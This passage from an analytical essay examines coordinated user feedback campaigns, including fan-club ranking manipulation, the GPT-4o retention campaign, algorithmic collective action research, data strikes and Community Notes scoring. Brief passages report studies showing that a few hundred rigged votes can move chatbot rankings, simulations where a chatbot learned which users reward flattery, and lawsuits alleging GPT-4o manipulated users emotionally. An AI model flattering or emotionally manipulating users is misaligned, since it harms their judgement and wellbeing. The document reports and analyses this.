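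The film-review site Rotten Tomatoes changed its rules the same year. In February 2019, after a wave of hostile comments about *Captain Marvel*, it stopped accepting comments on films before their release and stopped showing the percentage of users who wanted to see them. In May it began giving prominence to ratings from verified ticket buyers. Valve discards ratings after a campaign, whereas a ticket requirement makes it expensive to vote many times, though it doesn't make anyone more honest.

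Chatbot rankings have the same weakness. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and their votes determine the ranking. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues simulated vote rigging using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could move a model up the ranking. A real campaign would mislead people choosing a chatbot, but it would change the chatbots themselves only if developers trained on the votes or used the rankings to choose between versions.

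### How fan clubs get people to take part

Pop fans run campaigns on a much larger scale. They like, repost, comment and replay in bulk to make recommendation and ranking systems favour a particular star. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, spent two years with 43 organisers, or "core fans", from 12 Chinese fan clubs with at least 100,000 followers each. Two of the researchers joined the clubs' chat groups and did one to two hours of routine liking and reposting every weekday.

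Olson's theory predicts that such large groups will struggle, and one ordinary fan's reasoning closely matched his argument. She doubted that her small effort made a difference and added, "And if I don't do it, there will be other fans who will."

Most followers leave the work to others. The organisers estimated that about 10% of a club's followers join in simple daily tasks and 3% to 5% in complicated ones, rising to perhaps 20% for a big event such as an album release. These are rough guesses, and the organisers may overestimate because they want to think well of their clubs. Even if the estimates are right, about 80% of followers free ride at the busiest times. Fan clubs still succeed because they are so large. A club with 500,000 followers would have 50,000 people taking part on an ordinary day and 15,000 to 25,000 in a complicated task.

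The division of work also helps. Core fans do the laborious part, finding out how a platform ranks things. They collect instructions that rival clubs have published, test them and write a tutorial for their own members. A tutorial takes the same effort to write whether a hundred people follow it or a hundred thousand, so a few enthusiasts can provide it for everyone.

Organisers then make it as easy as possible for each member to contribute, which lowers c in the voluntary-contribution model. They mostly use pictures, which fans find easier to follow than text and quicker than video. One organiser makes her appeals in the morning, when many fans are at a computer and can take part with little effort. All the organisers agreed that people are more willing to join in when a task needs less attention.

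Organisers also try to convince members that the work matters by pointing to other stars who won advertising contracts after their numbers rose. When this isn't enough, they use what fans call guilt-tripping. An organiser reminds fans how hard their idol has struggled, tells them he has nobody else to rely on, and describes what will become of him if they do nothing. Guilt-tripping punishes fans for not contributing, unlike Andreoni's warm glow, which rewards people for giving. Some fans resent guilt-tripping as emotional coercion.

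Finally, contributors get something that others don't. One organiser said that fans do this work purely out of love, without any financial or other incentive, but also that clubs consider it when deciding who gets priority for concert tickets. Fans who refuse to take part remain on the edge of the community. Both are selective incentives in Olson's sense.

It is harder to tell whether this work achieves much. The organisers have no access to the platforms' data and judge success by whether their comments appear above those of rival clubs. One organiser received a tip from an employee of the company behind Weibo, a Chinese social network, and wrote new instructions based on it. The topic she was promoting then trended for about two hours. She took this as proof that the instructions worked, but the topic might have trended without them.

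The platforms' reactions are better evidence that the campaigns had some effect, since operators would otherwise have had little reason to change their systems. In December 2020, Weibo gave entertainment its own list of trending topics because fans were crowding out public news. In 2023, the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting plays with the sound off. Fans adapted each time, and Weibo has changed its comment ranking more than once.

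Large clubs can also be hard to coordinate. One way of promoting comments on Weibo works only for members with a certain status on the site. If others try it, the platform may treat them as bots and push their comments to the bottom. Chinese fans of Korean pop groups, whose clubs are smaller and easier to direct, let only qualified members use the method. Organisers for Chinese celebrities tell everyone to avoid it because they can't control who joins in. This fits the finding in *Sync or Sink* that a small, careful group can outperform a larger, careless one.

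Rival clubs also compete for the same places on the same lists. Karan and colleagues found in experiments that two groups acting at once can undo each other's work. If every club puts in an extra hour a day, the stars' rankings may hardly change, but fans lose the hour and other users still see a list full of celebrities.

Someone organising chatbot users this way would lack several of these advantages. She couldn't easily check who had rated what, so she would struggle to reward contributors. She also couldn't show members a result the same evening, the way Weibo's trending list does.

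### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest campaign over a chatbot relied on public complaints and made little use of ratings. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Users filled a Reddit question session with complaints to Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and within days he restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. He said OpenAI would watch how much people used it before deciding how long to keep it.

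According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an account of the campaign by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, this is the only time the campaigners have won. Their later demands became more modest. Several concern the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run the model.

| Date | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Bring GPT-4o back | OpenAI restored it for paying users |
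| September 2025 | Stop switching emotional conversations to another model | OpenAI defended this as a safety measure and continued |
| January–February 2026 | Cancel the planned retirement | GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February |
| February 2026 | Release the weights for non-commercial research | OpenAI did not respond |
| July 2026 | Release the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them | OpenAI did not respond |
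| October 2026 | Adopt an archive policy and release the weights of retired models | No response by 11 October |

The campaigners posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions and flooded the comments on Altman's live broadcasts. On 28 February, about thirty of them held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco with hundreds of paper cranes. By 11 October, 23,930 people had signed the main petition from April 2025, but only 472 had signed the one for releasing the weights.

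After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, developers could still use the model through the company's programming interface. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the last two general-purpose versions on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although its policy commits it to at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less.

A few very active people produced much of the public protest. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts on X with the campaign's hashtag from its first nine days, which came from only 381 accounts. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) counted 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, an average of almost ten posts per account.

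Most people who liked GPT-4o probably did nothing to keep it available. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If ChatGPT had, for example, 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people, about four times the number who had signed the petition by October. Keeping the model available would have been a public good for this group, so each person had an incentive to leave the work to others.

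Those who did take part had a lot at stake. In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. People who complained about losing their choice of model were also nearly twice as likely as others to talk about users' rights (28% of posts against 15%). Wu used a language model to classify the posts and found slightly more demands for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility than for access to GPT-4o. Wu has not finished checking that classification, so the difference may not be real.

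Lai explains the protest with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between *exit*, where dissatisfied customers leave, and *voice*, where they stay and complain. Someone who thinks of GPT-4o as a unique companion can't find it at another company, so complaining is the only option left. Wu's figures support this, since only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives.

Complaints about the removal of GPT-4o worked in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a model that had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days without giving users time to prepare. They did not work in February 2026, when OpenAI gave two weeks' notice and could point to newer models with adjustable warmth and, above all, to how few people still used GPT-4o. Usage, a form of implicit feedback, therefore seems to have counted for more than tens of thousands of signatures.

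The campaigners objected to the 0.1% figure, arguing that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. If so, the figure partly reflected OpenAI's earlier decisions, much as clicks on a recommender partly reflect which items it displayed.

The campaigners who wanted GPT-4o also had little to bargain with. They could only cancel their subscriptions, and there were too few of them for that to hurt OpenAI much. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues mention an earlier protest on Reddit in which 2,278 volunteer community leaders shut millions of readers out of large parts of the site and got the company to negotiate.

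### Capture or a minority's voice?

The restoration of August 2025 gave some users an option without taking GPT-5 away from anyone, so it was not capture. It may have harmed other users, since OpenAI later said that retiring old models lets it concentrate on the ones most people use, but this harm is indirect and probably small.

The campaign's influence on later models is harder to judge. OpenAI says that feedback from the subscribers who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. If this made the default warmer for everyone, a vocal minority changed the answers given to people who had never complained and may have preferred GPT-5 as it was. However, OpenAI also added settings for warmth and enthusiasm, which let those people turn both down. OpenAI made its statement while announcing an unpopular decision, so it had good reason to appear responsive,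 and it didn't say how much would have been different without the protest. On this evidence, the campaigners influenced a shared system but did not steer it against other users' interests.

A deeper objection is that the campaigners were not expressing their real interests. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o catered to people's preferences so well that it shaped its users into defending it. This argument has some support from experiments in which people preferred sycophantic answers that worsened their judgement. Several families have also sued OpenAI since August 2025, and seven further lawsuits that November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users emotionally in long conversations.

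But customers' loyalty to a product can't by itself show that it harms them, since any product that suits people well will have customers who fight to keep it. The argument from loyalty also doesn't account for the people who wanted the model for creative work, or the autistic users who, according to 量子位, relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words. The campaign is best described as expressing the strong preferences of a minority, some of whom may have been wrong about what was good for them.

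The later demands differ in how much they would affect others. Keeping a copy of the weights has almost no effect on other users, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve those of every model it has released for as long as the company exists. Publishing the weights would affect others more, because OpenAI could no longer correct or withdraw the model. The coalition behind the July demand pointed out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, but these categories don't cover the emotional harm that the lawsuits allege.

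### The campaigns that nobody recorded

These cases are a poor guide to how often campaigns succeed. We know about the Digg Patriots in such detail only because somebody leaked their emails. Few people would remember the attempt to provoke Tay if it had failed. The core fans whom Xiao and colleagues studied had each organised more than 30 special campaigns, so the research leaves out clubs that collapsed after their first attempt. Petitions give some idea of these missing failures, because they leave a public record even when they fail. Xiao and colleagues cite research showing that over 99% of Change.org petitions for better privacy protection never achieve their aim.

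The record leaves out some successes that organisers kept secret, as well as failures that nobody noticed. A group that had raised one restaurant's score, or one model's rank, would have good reason to hide it. We therefore can't assume that the true success rate is lower than the famous cases suggest, although it probably is for open campaigns such as petitions.

This gap matters most for chatbots. None of the campaigns described here tried to change a commercial chatbot through its rating buttons. On Digg, anyone could see a story disappear from the front page and wonder why, but only the operator sees a chatbot's ratings. Each new version also combines so many changes that even the participants could not tell whether their ratings had made a difference. Outsiders might never find out about such a campaign, so a lack of public reports would be weak evidence that nobody had tried one.

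## Can a group's coordinated action help users who take no part?

A campaign counts as capture only if it leaves other users worse off, and some organised groups try to make them better off. Readers on TikTok, for example, have encouraged one another to engage with posts about books by marginalised authors, whom they believe the recommender neglects. In the 2026 version of *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata work out when such a campaign improves recommendations for people who never joined it.

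### How a recommender loses a minority's tastes

Collaborative filtering can fail readers with unusual tastes. If a niche book has only a few fans and the recommender never happens to show it to them, the system may estimate everyone's interest in the book as zero and stop recommending it. Fedorova and colleagues give examples in which this happens with as few as 2 of 100 possible ratings missing.

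Their game simplifies this process. Each user scores every item, sincerely or not, and the score stands for all their clicks, comments and viewing time. The recommender keeps only the patterns of shared taste whose weight exceeds a cut-off, α. It then recommends to each user the item with the highest estimated score for them, breaking ties in favour of the most popular item. A lower cut-off would preserve more tastes but take more time and computing power.

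Suppose there are four bestsellers, each with 100 fans who score it 10 and everything else 0. Four other readers score one poetry book 10 and everything else 0. When groups have no books in common, the weight of each book's pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. Each bestseller's pattern therefore has a weight of √(100 × 10²) = 100, and the poetry book's has a weight of √(4 × 10²) = 20. With a cut-off of 50, the recommender keeps the bestsellers' patterns and discards the poetry book's. Even though everyone scored honestly, the 400 bestseller fans all get their favourite book, while the poetry readers get a bestseller they don't want.

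### Pretending to like poetry

Now suppose that 25 fans of each bestseller, 100 helpers in all, engage with the poetry book despite having no interest in it. The result depends on how high a score they give it.

| Helpers' score for the poetry book | Weight of the weakest pattern | Poetry readers get | Helpers get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | a bestseller | their favourite |
| 5 | 46 | a bestseller | their favourite |
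| 8 | 64 | the poetry book | their favourite |
| 12 | 77 | the poetry book | the poetry book |

A score of 5 is too low to lift the pattern above the cut-off, but a score of 12 exceeds the 10 that helpers give their own favourites, so the recommender sends the helpers poetry instead.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign succeeds if it meets two conditions. The helpers' score, η, must be lower than the score any mainstream user gives their own favourite. It must also satisfy

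√(min{σ², η²c + b²} − η√n × A) > α.

Here σ is the weight of the weakest mainstream pattern, c is the number of helpers, b² is the sum of the squared scores from the niche item's real fans, and n is the number of mainstream items. A is the highest total score the helpers give to any one mainstream item. With a score of 8, the left-hand side is √(6,800 − 4,000), or about 53, just above the cut-off of 50.

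The subtracted term grows with η, while the first term stops growing once it reaches σ², so too high a score can void the guarantee even before helpers start getting the wrong book. The subtracted term also shows why helpers should have varied tastes. If all 100 were fans of the same bestseller, the recommender would treat liking the poetry book as part of liking that bestseller, and would recommend the bestseller to the poetry readers.

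When both conditions hold, the niche item's fans get what they want and nobody's recommendation gets worse. This result doesn't count the helpers' effort. Other minorities gain nothing, since the recommender still ignores their favourites. The main version of the result assumes that the majority and the minority have no tastes in common and that the niche item's fans like nothing else, though the paper proves a similar result under looser assumptions.

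The result also depends on each user getting a personal recommendation. If a chatbot has one default answer length, a campaign for shorter answers also shortens them for people who wanted long ones. Pharmacists who coordinated to correct a chatbot's answers about a rarely used drug would avoid this problem, because nobody who asks about the drug wants the wrong dose.

The platform may also gain from a protest against its own recommender. If it cares about how much users like their recommendations, its total in the example rises from 4,000 points to 4,040. If it cares about engagement, as a company that sells advertising might, its total rises from 4,040 to 4,840, because the helpers' pretended interest counts in full. This second gain depends on pretended interest being worth as much as real interest, which advertisers might dispute. Fedorova and colleagues also accept that a platform with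 other aims could lose.

### Ten neglected authors

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on real readers' histories from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 users who read young-adult fiction. Given four books from 2015, the model had to pick the two that each user had added to their shelf. It got at least one right for 98.8% of test users. But when the choice was between a less popular book and popular ones, it almost always chose the popular ones, even for readers who had shelved the less popular book.

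The researchers then picked ten authors whom the model rarely recommended correctly. They altered the data of 80% of mainstream readers, meaning those whose correct recommendations included one of the 30 most popular books. Each simulated helper added one of the ten authors' 2015 books to their shelf and interacted with earlier books by one, three or seven of the authors.

The campaign greatly improved the recommendations. In 149 cases, a test reader had shelved one of the ten authors' books and the alternatives were by popular authors. The original model recommended the right book in 47 of these cases, and the model trained on the mildest version of the campaign did so in 145. When helpers made the extra effort of promoting seven authors' earlier books, the figure was no higher, at 142.

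Overall accuracy fell by at most 0.2%, but this measure counts a user as well served if at least one of the two recommendations is right, so some mainstream readers could have lost a good recommendation without lowering it. The test is strong evidence that helpers can help neglected books, but weaker evidence that they can do so without making anyone's recommendations worse.

### Would four in five people help?

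Mainstream helpers don't want the books they promote, so they gain nothing if the group succeeds and have no selfish reason to join, however large it becomes. Fedorova and colleagues argue that helping is worthwhile for anyone who cares even slightly about the minority, but this is true only if helping takes no effort. In the example, the poetry readers gain 40 points in total. A helper who values a stranger's point at a hundredth of her own would accept at most 0.4 points' worth of effort to achieve that gain alone, and less if she expected the other 99 to manage without her.

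Some people do make this kind of effort. In May 2025, Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people in the US who take part in paid online studies. Of these, 32 had tried to influence other people's feeds. Twenty had done so by interacting with content and 20 by deliberately avoiding it, including eight who had done both. One had liked, shared and commented on a stranger's fundraising video so that more people would see it.

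That is far short of 80% of mainstream users promoting the same ten authors. The 32 had acted at different times, on different platforms and for different causes. Only 57 of the 100 believed that their behaviour affected other people's recommendations. Of the 20 who had promoted something, 16 mentioned sources they liked or morally supported, so some were helping creators they already enjoyed. Even in Chinese fan clubs, whose members adore the star they promote, organisers estimated that at most about 20% of followers take part at the busiest times.

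Volunteers can't realistically reach 80% participation, but they may not need to. Fedorova and colleagues expect that far fewer helpers would be enough because the improvement was so large, though retraining the model was too expensive for them to check. In the poetry example, 40 helpers, a tenth of mainstream readers, would be enough if they were spread evenly across the four bestsellers and gave a score of 8. In the playlist experiments, well under 1% of playlists was enough to get a song recommended to strangers. Nobody has yet shown how few helpers could have rescued the ten authors.

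### When the minority changes its own data

Members of a neglected group have more reason to act than outsiders because they benefit from the result. In *Fairness for the People, by the People*, Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025) studied what such a group can do about a model that makes yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a recruitment company trains a model to recognise management skills, using mostly the CVs of people with degrees. The model may overlook the minority of applicants who learned to manage on the job. If some of them agree to describe running shifts in a shop as management experience, the model can learn to recognise similar applicants, including those who never heard of the agreement.

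The group has to choose carefully who changes a "no" to a "yes", ideally picking people who would have had a "yes" if they had belonged to the majority. Nobody can observe that directly, so Ben-Dov and colleagues estimated it in three ways: by training a model on majority members alone and applying it to the minority, by counting how many of each person's closest matches in the majority had a "yes", and by measuring how close each person was to majority members who had one. With each method, the group generally needed fewer changes than if it chose people at random.

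*Minority Collective Action for User-Side Fairness* measures unfairness as the average of two gaps between the minority and the majority, one in how often people who merit a "yes" get one and the other in how often people who don't merit a "yes" get one anyway. In a small illustration, changing six labels cut unfairness by over 75% with hardly any loss of accuracy. On real data, the lowest unfairness that participants could achieve kept falling until about 30% of the minority took part, then levelled off. Knowing the data of only ten majority members worked nearly as well as knowing everyone's, although participants then had to change more labels.

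After a certain number of changes, however, unfairness rose again because the model began to disadvantage the majority. Ben-Dov and colleagues also show that a minority acting alone can't generally make a model perfectly fair. The company could do so by changing its own methods, but this made the model much less accurate in the researchers' tests.

A participation rate of 30% is more plausible than 80%, particularly in a close community, but free riding remains a problem because the other 70% of the minority get the same fairer model without changing anything. Ben-Dov and colleagues cite research showing that people join such efforts when their community or the media encourage them.

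Changing labels can also mean lying. Describing shift work as management experience may be accurate, and a patient who stops writing "fine" when still in pain gives a treatment model better data. But if a label records whether someone repaid a loan, false labels could lead a bank to lend to other members of the minority who can't afford to repay, which would harm the people the group meant to help.

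By contrast, in *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026), a group leaves the model as it is and works out how members should alter the data they submit. This raised accuracy for the worst-served group in most tests. Since the model doesn't change, anyone who submits unaltered data, including people outside the group, gains nothing and so can't free ride.

### Withholding data or giving it to a rival

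A group can also try to make the company change its behaviour. In a *data strike*, users delete or withhold their data so that the company's models get worse. They go back to contributing only if the company makes concessions, such as a better privacy policy. Everyone would benefit from that policy, including people who never joined the strike.

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) used film ratings from MovieLens to simulate strikes by users. When 30% of users went on strike, the recommender lost about half the benefit of personalisation on a set of a million ratings and 37% on a set of 20 million. On the smaller set, a strike by 37.5% reduced the recommender's accuracy to that of a method from 1999. These losses are small in absolute terms, because personalisation raised the share of recommended films that users liked by only 1.4 percentage points on the smaller set. Vincent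 and colleagues argue that such small differences can be worth a great deal to a company like Netflix.

Until the company gives in, the strike harms people who take no part. When 30% of users went on strike, the others lost about 25% of the benefit of personalisation on the smaller dataset and 4% on the larger one. People who resembled the strikers suffered most. When half of all women went on strike, recommendations for the remaining women worsened about four times as much as those for men. For under-18s, the corresponding ratio was nine. A minority that strikes for its own interests may therefore do most harm to the members of that minority who don't join.

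Getting 30% of users to strike would also be extremely hard. At Netflix, that would have been about 55 million people, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*. Vincent and colleagues call 30% realistic because surveys found that 28% to 35% of consumers had chosen or avoided products for political reasons. But those people had done so at some time, over any issue, whereas a data strike needs them all to target one company at once. The simulations also don't show whether a company would make concessions.

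*Conscious data contribution* means giving data to a competitor whose conduct the group prefers. Members can keep using the original service, because two companies can learn from the same data. In *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated a small company competing with a large one on two recommendation tasks and two classification tasks. With data from 20% of users, the small company got at least 80% of the way from a basic model to the best achievable performance on all four tasks. In some cases, data from 5% of users got it halfway.

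Giving ratings to a large company's small competitor takes fewer people than a strike because ratings have diminishing returns. The small company learns a lot from its first thousand ratings, while the large one barely notices losing its millionth. Users who take no part can benefit too, since they gain a better alternative and the large company may have to improve in response.

How much non-participants benefit depends on the product. A model that identifies toxic comments works equally well for people who contributed nothing. A film recommender has no data on a new user's taste, so it can offer little more than popular films until that user supplies some. Vincent and Hecht point out that if 10% of users contributed data and everybody then switched to the recommender, it would serve the other 90% poorly. People therefore have a reason to contribute rather than free ride, but the first contributors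 also help everyone else less.

### Who decides what is good for others?

All these groups act on behalf of people who haven't asked them to. In the poetry example, the helpers know which book the four readers want, but real helpers have to guess, and they may care more about the author than about the readers. The TikTok campaigns aim to help marginalised authors, whereas the model includes only benefits to readers. If helpers get an author's books recommended to people who don't want them, the author benefits but those readers are worse off.

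People's reasons for avoiding content are even more contentious. Of the 20 survey participants who had avoided content to keep it out of other people's feeds, eight wanted to limit material they considered harmful and seven mentioned politics. One skipped a sensational news post to keep from spreading misinformation. Someone who disagreed about that post could fairly call this an attempt to decide what strangers read. Ben-Dov and colleagues warn that groups could use the same methods to harm other communities. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* notes that research has almost entirely considered a single group acting alone, so few studies address what happens when rival groups each claim to be helping the same people.

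The main reply to this objection is that feedback also favours some users over others when nobody organises. In the poetry example, 404 honest readers produced a system that gave 400 of them exactly what they wanted and four of them nothing of value. No one chose that result, which came from the size of each group and the operator's cut-off. Leaving it alone would also have been a decision about what the poetry readers get.

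This is a good answer to anyone who treats unorganised feedback as neutral, but it doesn't justify every attempt to correct that feedback. The 100 helpers could equally have promoted a book nobody wanted, and their own feeds would have looked the same. A better justification would be evidence that the intended beneficiaries like what they get and that other users haven't lost out. The Goodreads researchers had some such evidence, because their test readers had put the neglected books on their own shelves. Someone boosting a video on TikTok can't see who receives it as a result, or whether those people wanted it.

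## What can the operator do about free riding and capture?

An operator can see far more of its system than any group of users, and it decides whom to ask for feedback and whose ratings to count. Its main difficulty is that efforts to get more feedback tend to lower its quality, and defenses against campaigns tend to discourage or exclude honest users.

### Paying for ratings

The most direct remedy for free riding is to reward only contributors. Smith and Azose (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Feedback for Large Language Models by Granting Query Credits*, propose that chatbot users earn extra queries by scoring answers. Users could score answers to their own questions, to the developer's test questions or, with permission, to other users' questions.

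Suppose checking an answer takes effort worth 1 cent, and tapping a score at random takes effort worth 0.1 cents. If every score earns a 2-cent credit, a careful user gains 1 cent and a random tapper gains 1.9 cents. Smith and Azose would therefore verify scores against ones the operator already knows or ones other users gave. Suppose the operator pays only for scores that match, and that careful users match 90% of the time and random tappers 50%. With a 2-cent credit, a careful user gains 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 cents on average and a random tapper gains 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9 cents, so random tapping still pays better. Checking pays better only when the credit is worth more than 2.25 cents.

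Verification has its own drawbacks. An operator learns nothing new from questions whose correct score it already knows. On other questions, users earn the most credit by guessing what the majority will say, so a pharmacist who knows that a popular answer gives the wrong dose would lose credit for marking it down.

Smith and Azose don't report a trial. In the ferry game, a bonus did bring in more accurate raters, but chatbot users often can't tell whether an answer is right.

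### Asking the right people at the right time

An operator doesn't need everyone's feedback all the time. In *Collective Upkeep*, Madsen and Shmaya (2025) compare a recommender to a machine that works while the operator knows the current products, breaks when new ones replace them, and works again once enough users have tried the new ones. Users who try an unknown product contribute by risking a bad one. If users had to obey, the best plan would be to ask for contributions only when the machine is broken, and then from everyone for whom the burden is small enough.

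However, users can leave. In one of the paper's examples, there are three groups of equal size, and contributing lowers any user's payoff by 1. A working recommender is worth 5 to enthusiasts, 1 to ordinary users and 0.1 to occasional users. If nobody could leave, everyone would contribute during breakdowns and the recommender would work half the time. An enthusiast would get 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2, an ordinary user 0 and an occasional user −0.45, so occasional users would quit if they could.

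When users can leave and the operator has to rely on what they say about their preferences, the best plan has two tiers. Enthusiasts get full access and contribute throughout every breakdown. Ordinary users contribute much less but get good recommendations only two-thirds of the time that the recommender works. Occasional users still leave. Under this plan, the recommender works only 30% of the time, and the combined benefit to one user from each group falls from 1.55 to 0.8.

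Restricting ordinary users' access, though it looks wasteful, stops enthusiasts from posing as ordinary users. If ordinary users had full access and light duties, an enthusiast posing as one would get 0.3 × 5 − 0.2 = 1.3. With restricted access she gets 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.8, the same as she gets for telling the truth.

Madsen and Shmaya prove that an operator never needs more than two tiers. A platform could offer them as a simple setting, with better recommendations for people who agree to try more untested products. The model assumes that there are no payments, that the operator cares only about users' welfare, and that users can't tell which recommendations are tests. Users would therefore know roughly how much they contribute but not when.

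Chatbot operators already ask for feedback at moments they choose. OpenAI occasionally shows ChatGPT users two answers to the same question and asks which is better. An operator could make more of these requests just after releasing a new version, or on subjects where ratings are scarce.

### Giving users a reason of their own

Personalisation makes feedback worthwhile for users even without payment. In the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues, people who expected personal recommendations gave more likes and dislikes. But feedback that mainly changes one person's answers does less for everyone else.

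Suppose a correction to the shared default takes 1 cent's worth of effort and would be worth 1,000 cents to all users combined, but nobody makes it because each user's own share is too small. If the chatbot instead applies a user's correction mainly to her own later answers, it might be worth 3 cents to her and 10 cents to everyone else combined. She now makes the correction, and other users get 10 cents instead of nothing, but about 990 cents less than they could have had.

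The operator has to separate complaints about taste from complaints about facts, and apply the factual ones to everyone. Other users may not want shorter answers or vegan recipes, so they lose nothing if the chatbot makes those changes only for the person who asked. But if a pharmacist disputes a wrong dose and the chatbot remembers this only for the pharmacist, everyone else still gets the wrong dose. The operator also has to watch for a chatbot that learns which users reward flattery, as happened in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

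### Telling careful users from careless ones

Operators can also discard the worst of the feedback they receive. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), part of Meta's work on its chatbot BlenderBot 3, describes a model trained to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from "helpers", who labelled honestly, and "trolls", who did not. With helpers alone, the model was wrong 4% of the time. When half of the contributors were trolls who swapped the labels, the error rate rose to 31%. Removing all the trolls' data brought it down to 8%, still above 4% because the model had less data to learn from.

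The 8% is a best case, because it assumes that the operator knows exactly who the trolls are. *Users as Annotators* proposes a way to find out who is paying attention. The operator takes the two answers in a comparison from different models, one stronger than the other. If μ is the share of comparisons in which people in general prefer the stronger model, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, the user chooses the stronger model with probability

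1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

If μ is 0.9, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 90% of the time, and someone who clicks at random chooses it 50% of the time. After 50 comparisons, the attentive user will have chosen it about 45 times and the random clicker about 25 times, so the operator can easily tell them apart. After five comparisons, the counts will be about four or five and two or three, and the operator would often mistake one user for the other.

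The researchers tested filtering out careless users in a simulation of 400 users, each of whom compared 50 pairs of answers. They trained one chatbot on all the data and another on data from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. In four tests, filtering raised the trained chatbot's win rate against the original chatbot by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering did not help when both answers in a pair came from the same model, because attentive and careless users looked alike.

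The test also makes users read a weaker model's answers, and it assumes that people broadly agree on which answers are better. A careful reader who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers half the time would look the same as someone who clicks at random, so the operator would discard her ratings.

### A rule that requires opponents to agree

An attentiveness test won't stop an organised group, whose members may read every answer closely. An operator can counter such groups by using medians instead of averages, adding privacy noise during training or, as Steam does, leaving out all reviews posted during a campaign. X, formerly Twitter, uses information about which users usually agree with each other.

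In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if it has support from people who tend to disagree about other notes. Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar systems.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the calculation. From past ratings, an algorithm gives each rater a position on a scale, which mostly corresponds to political orientation. The predicted rating of a note is

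μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ,

where μ is the average level of ratings, iᵤ is the rater's general generosity, fᵤ is the rater's position, fₙ is the note's political slant and iₙ is its score. Once the raters' positions are known, this amounts to plotting each rating against the rater's position and drawing the straight line that fits best. The slope is the note's slant. Its score is the height of the line at the political midpoint, minus an allowance for generosity. X generally displays notes that score above 0.40.

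Suppose left-wing raters are at −0.5, right-wing raters are at 0.5 and the allowance is 0.2.

| | Left-wing raters who find it helpful | Right-wing raters who find it helpful | Overall approval | Height at midpoint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

X displays note B but not note A, although more people like A. Another thousand left-wing supporters wouldn't help A, because the line would still run from 1 on the left to 0 on the right. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second condition that A would also fail, which is that the slope must be between −0.5 and 0.5. The real calculation also pulls scores towards zero, which makes it harder for a note to qualify with only a few ratings.

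A campaign like the Digg Patriots' would achieve less on X, because a hundred people who always vote together count as one side. A chatbot's operator would find this rule hard to copy because it works only if many people rate the same item, and most chatbot answers have a single reader.

### Why most notes never appear

By January 2025, volunteers had written 1.85 million notes. X was displaying 7.9% of them and had rejected 4.0%, while 88.1% were waiting for more ratings, according to Selvam and colleagues. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, found that 88% were still waiting in October 2026. Notes that do appear often arrive late. *The trust consensus paradox*, ISD's study of false claims about two hurricanes in 2024, found that only 10% of the widely shared claims it sampled got a visible note, after 46 hours on average.

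Free riding can explain only some of the notes labeled "Needs More Ratings", because the label covers both notes with too few ratings and notes with plenty of ratings that a filter holds back because nearly all their support comes from one political side. Figures in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the US think tank R Street, indicate that of roughly 22,500 AI-written notes waiting in March 2026, 7,040 lacked ratings and the filter was blocking the rest. If so, a shortage of raters explains a little under a third of the backlog of AI notes, and disagreement between raters explains most of it.

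R Street estimates that about 6,200 of the 7,040 notes would appear if people rated them. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that notes nobody rated are as good as those that raters chose to look at.

Almost 1.3 million people have signed up, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*, and more than 280,000 of them have written at least one note. But Truong and colleagues report that only 44% of people who wrote their first note in late 2024 were still active six months later, down from 63% in early 2023. People whose notes never appear are less likely to continue, so the strict rule may itself reduce the supply of notes. New writers seem to have made up for the losses so far, since R Street found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month between September 2025 and March 2026.

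### AI writes the notes and people rate them
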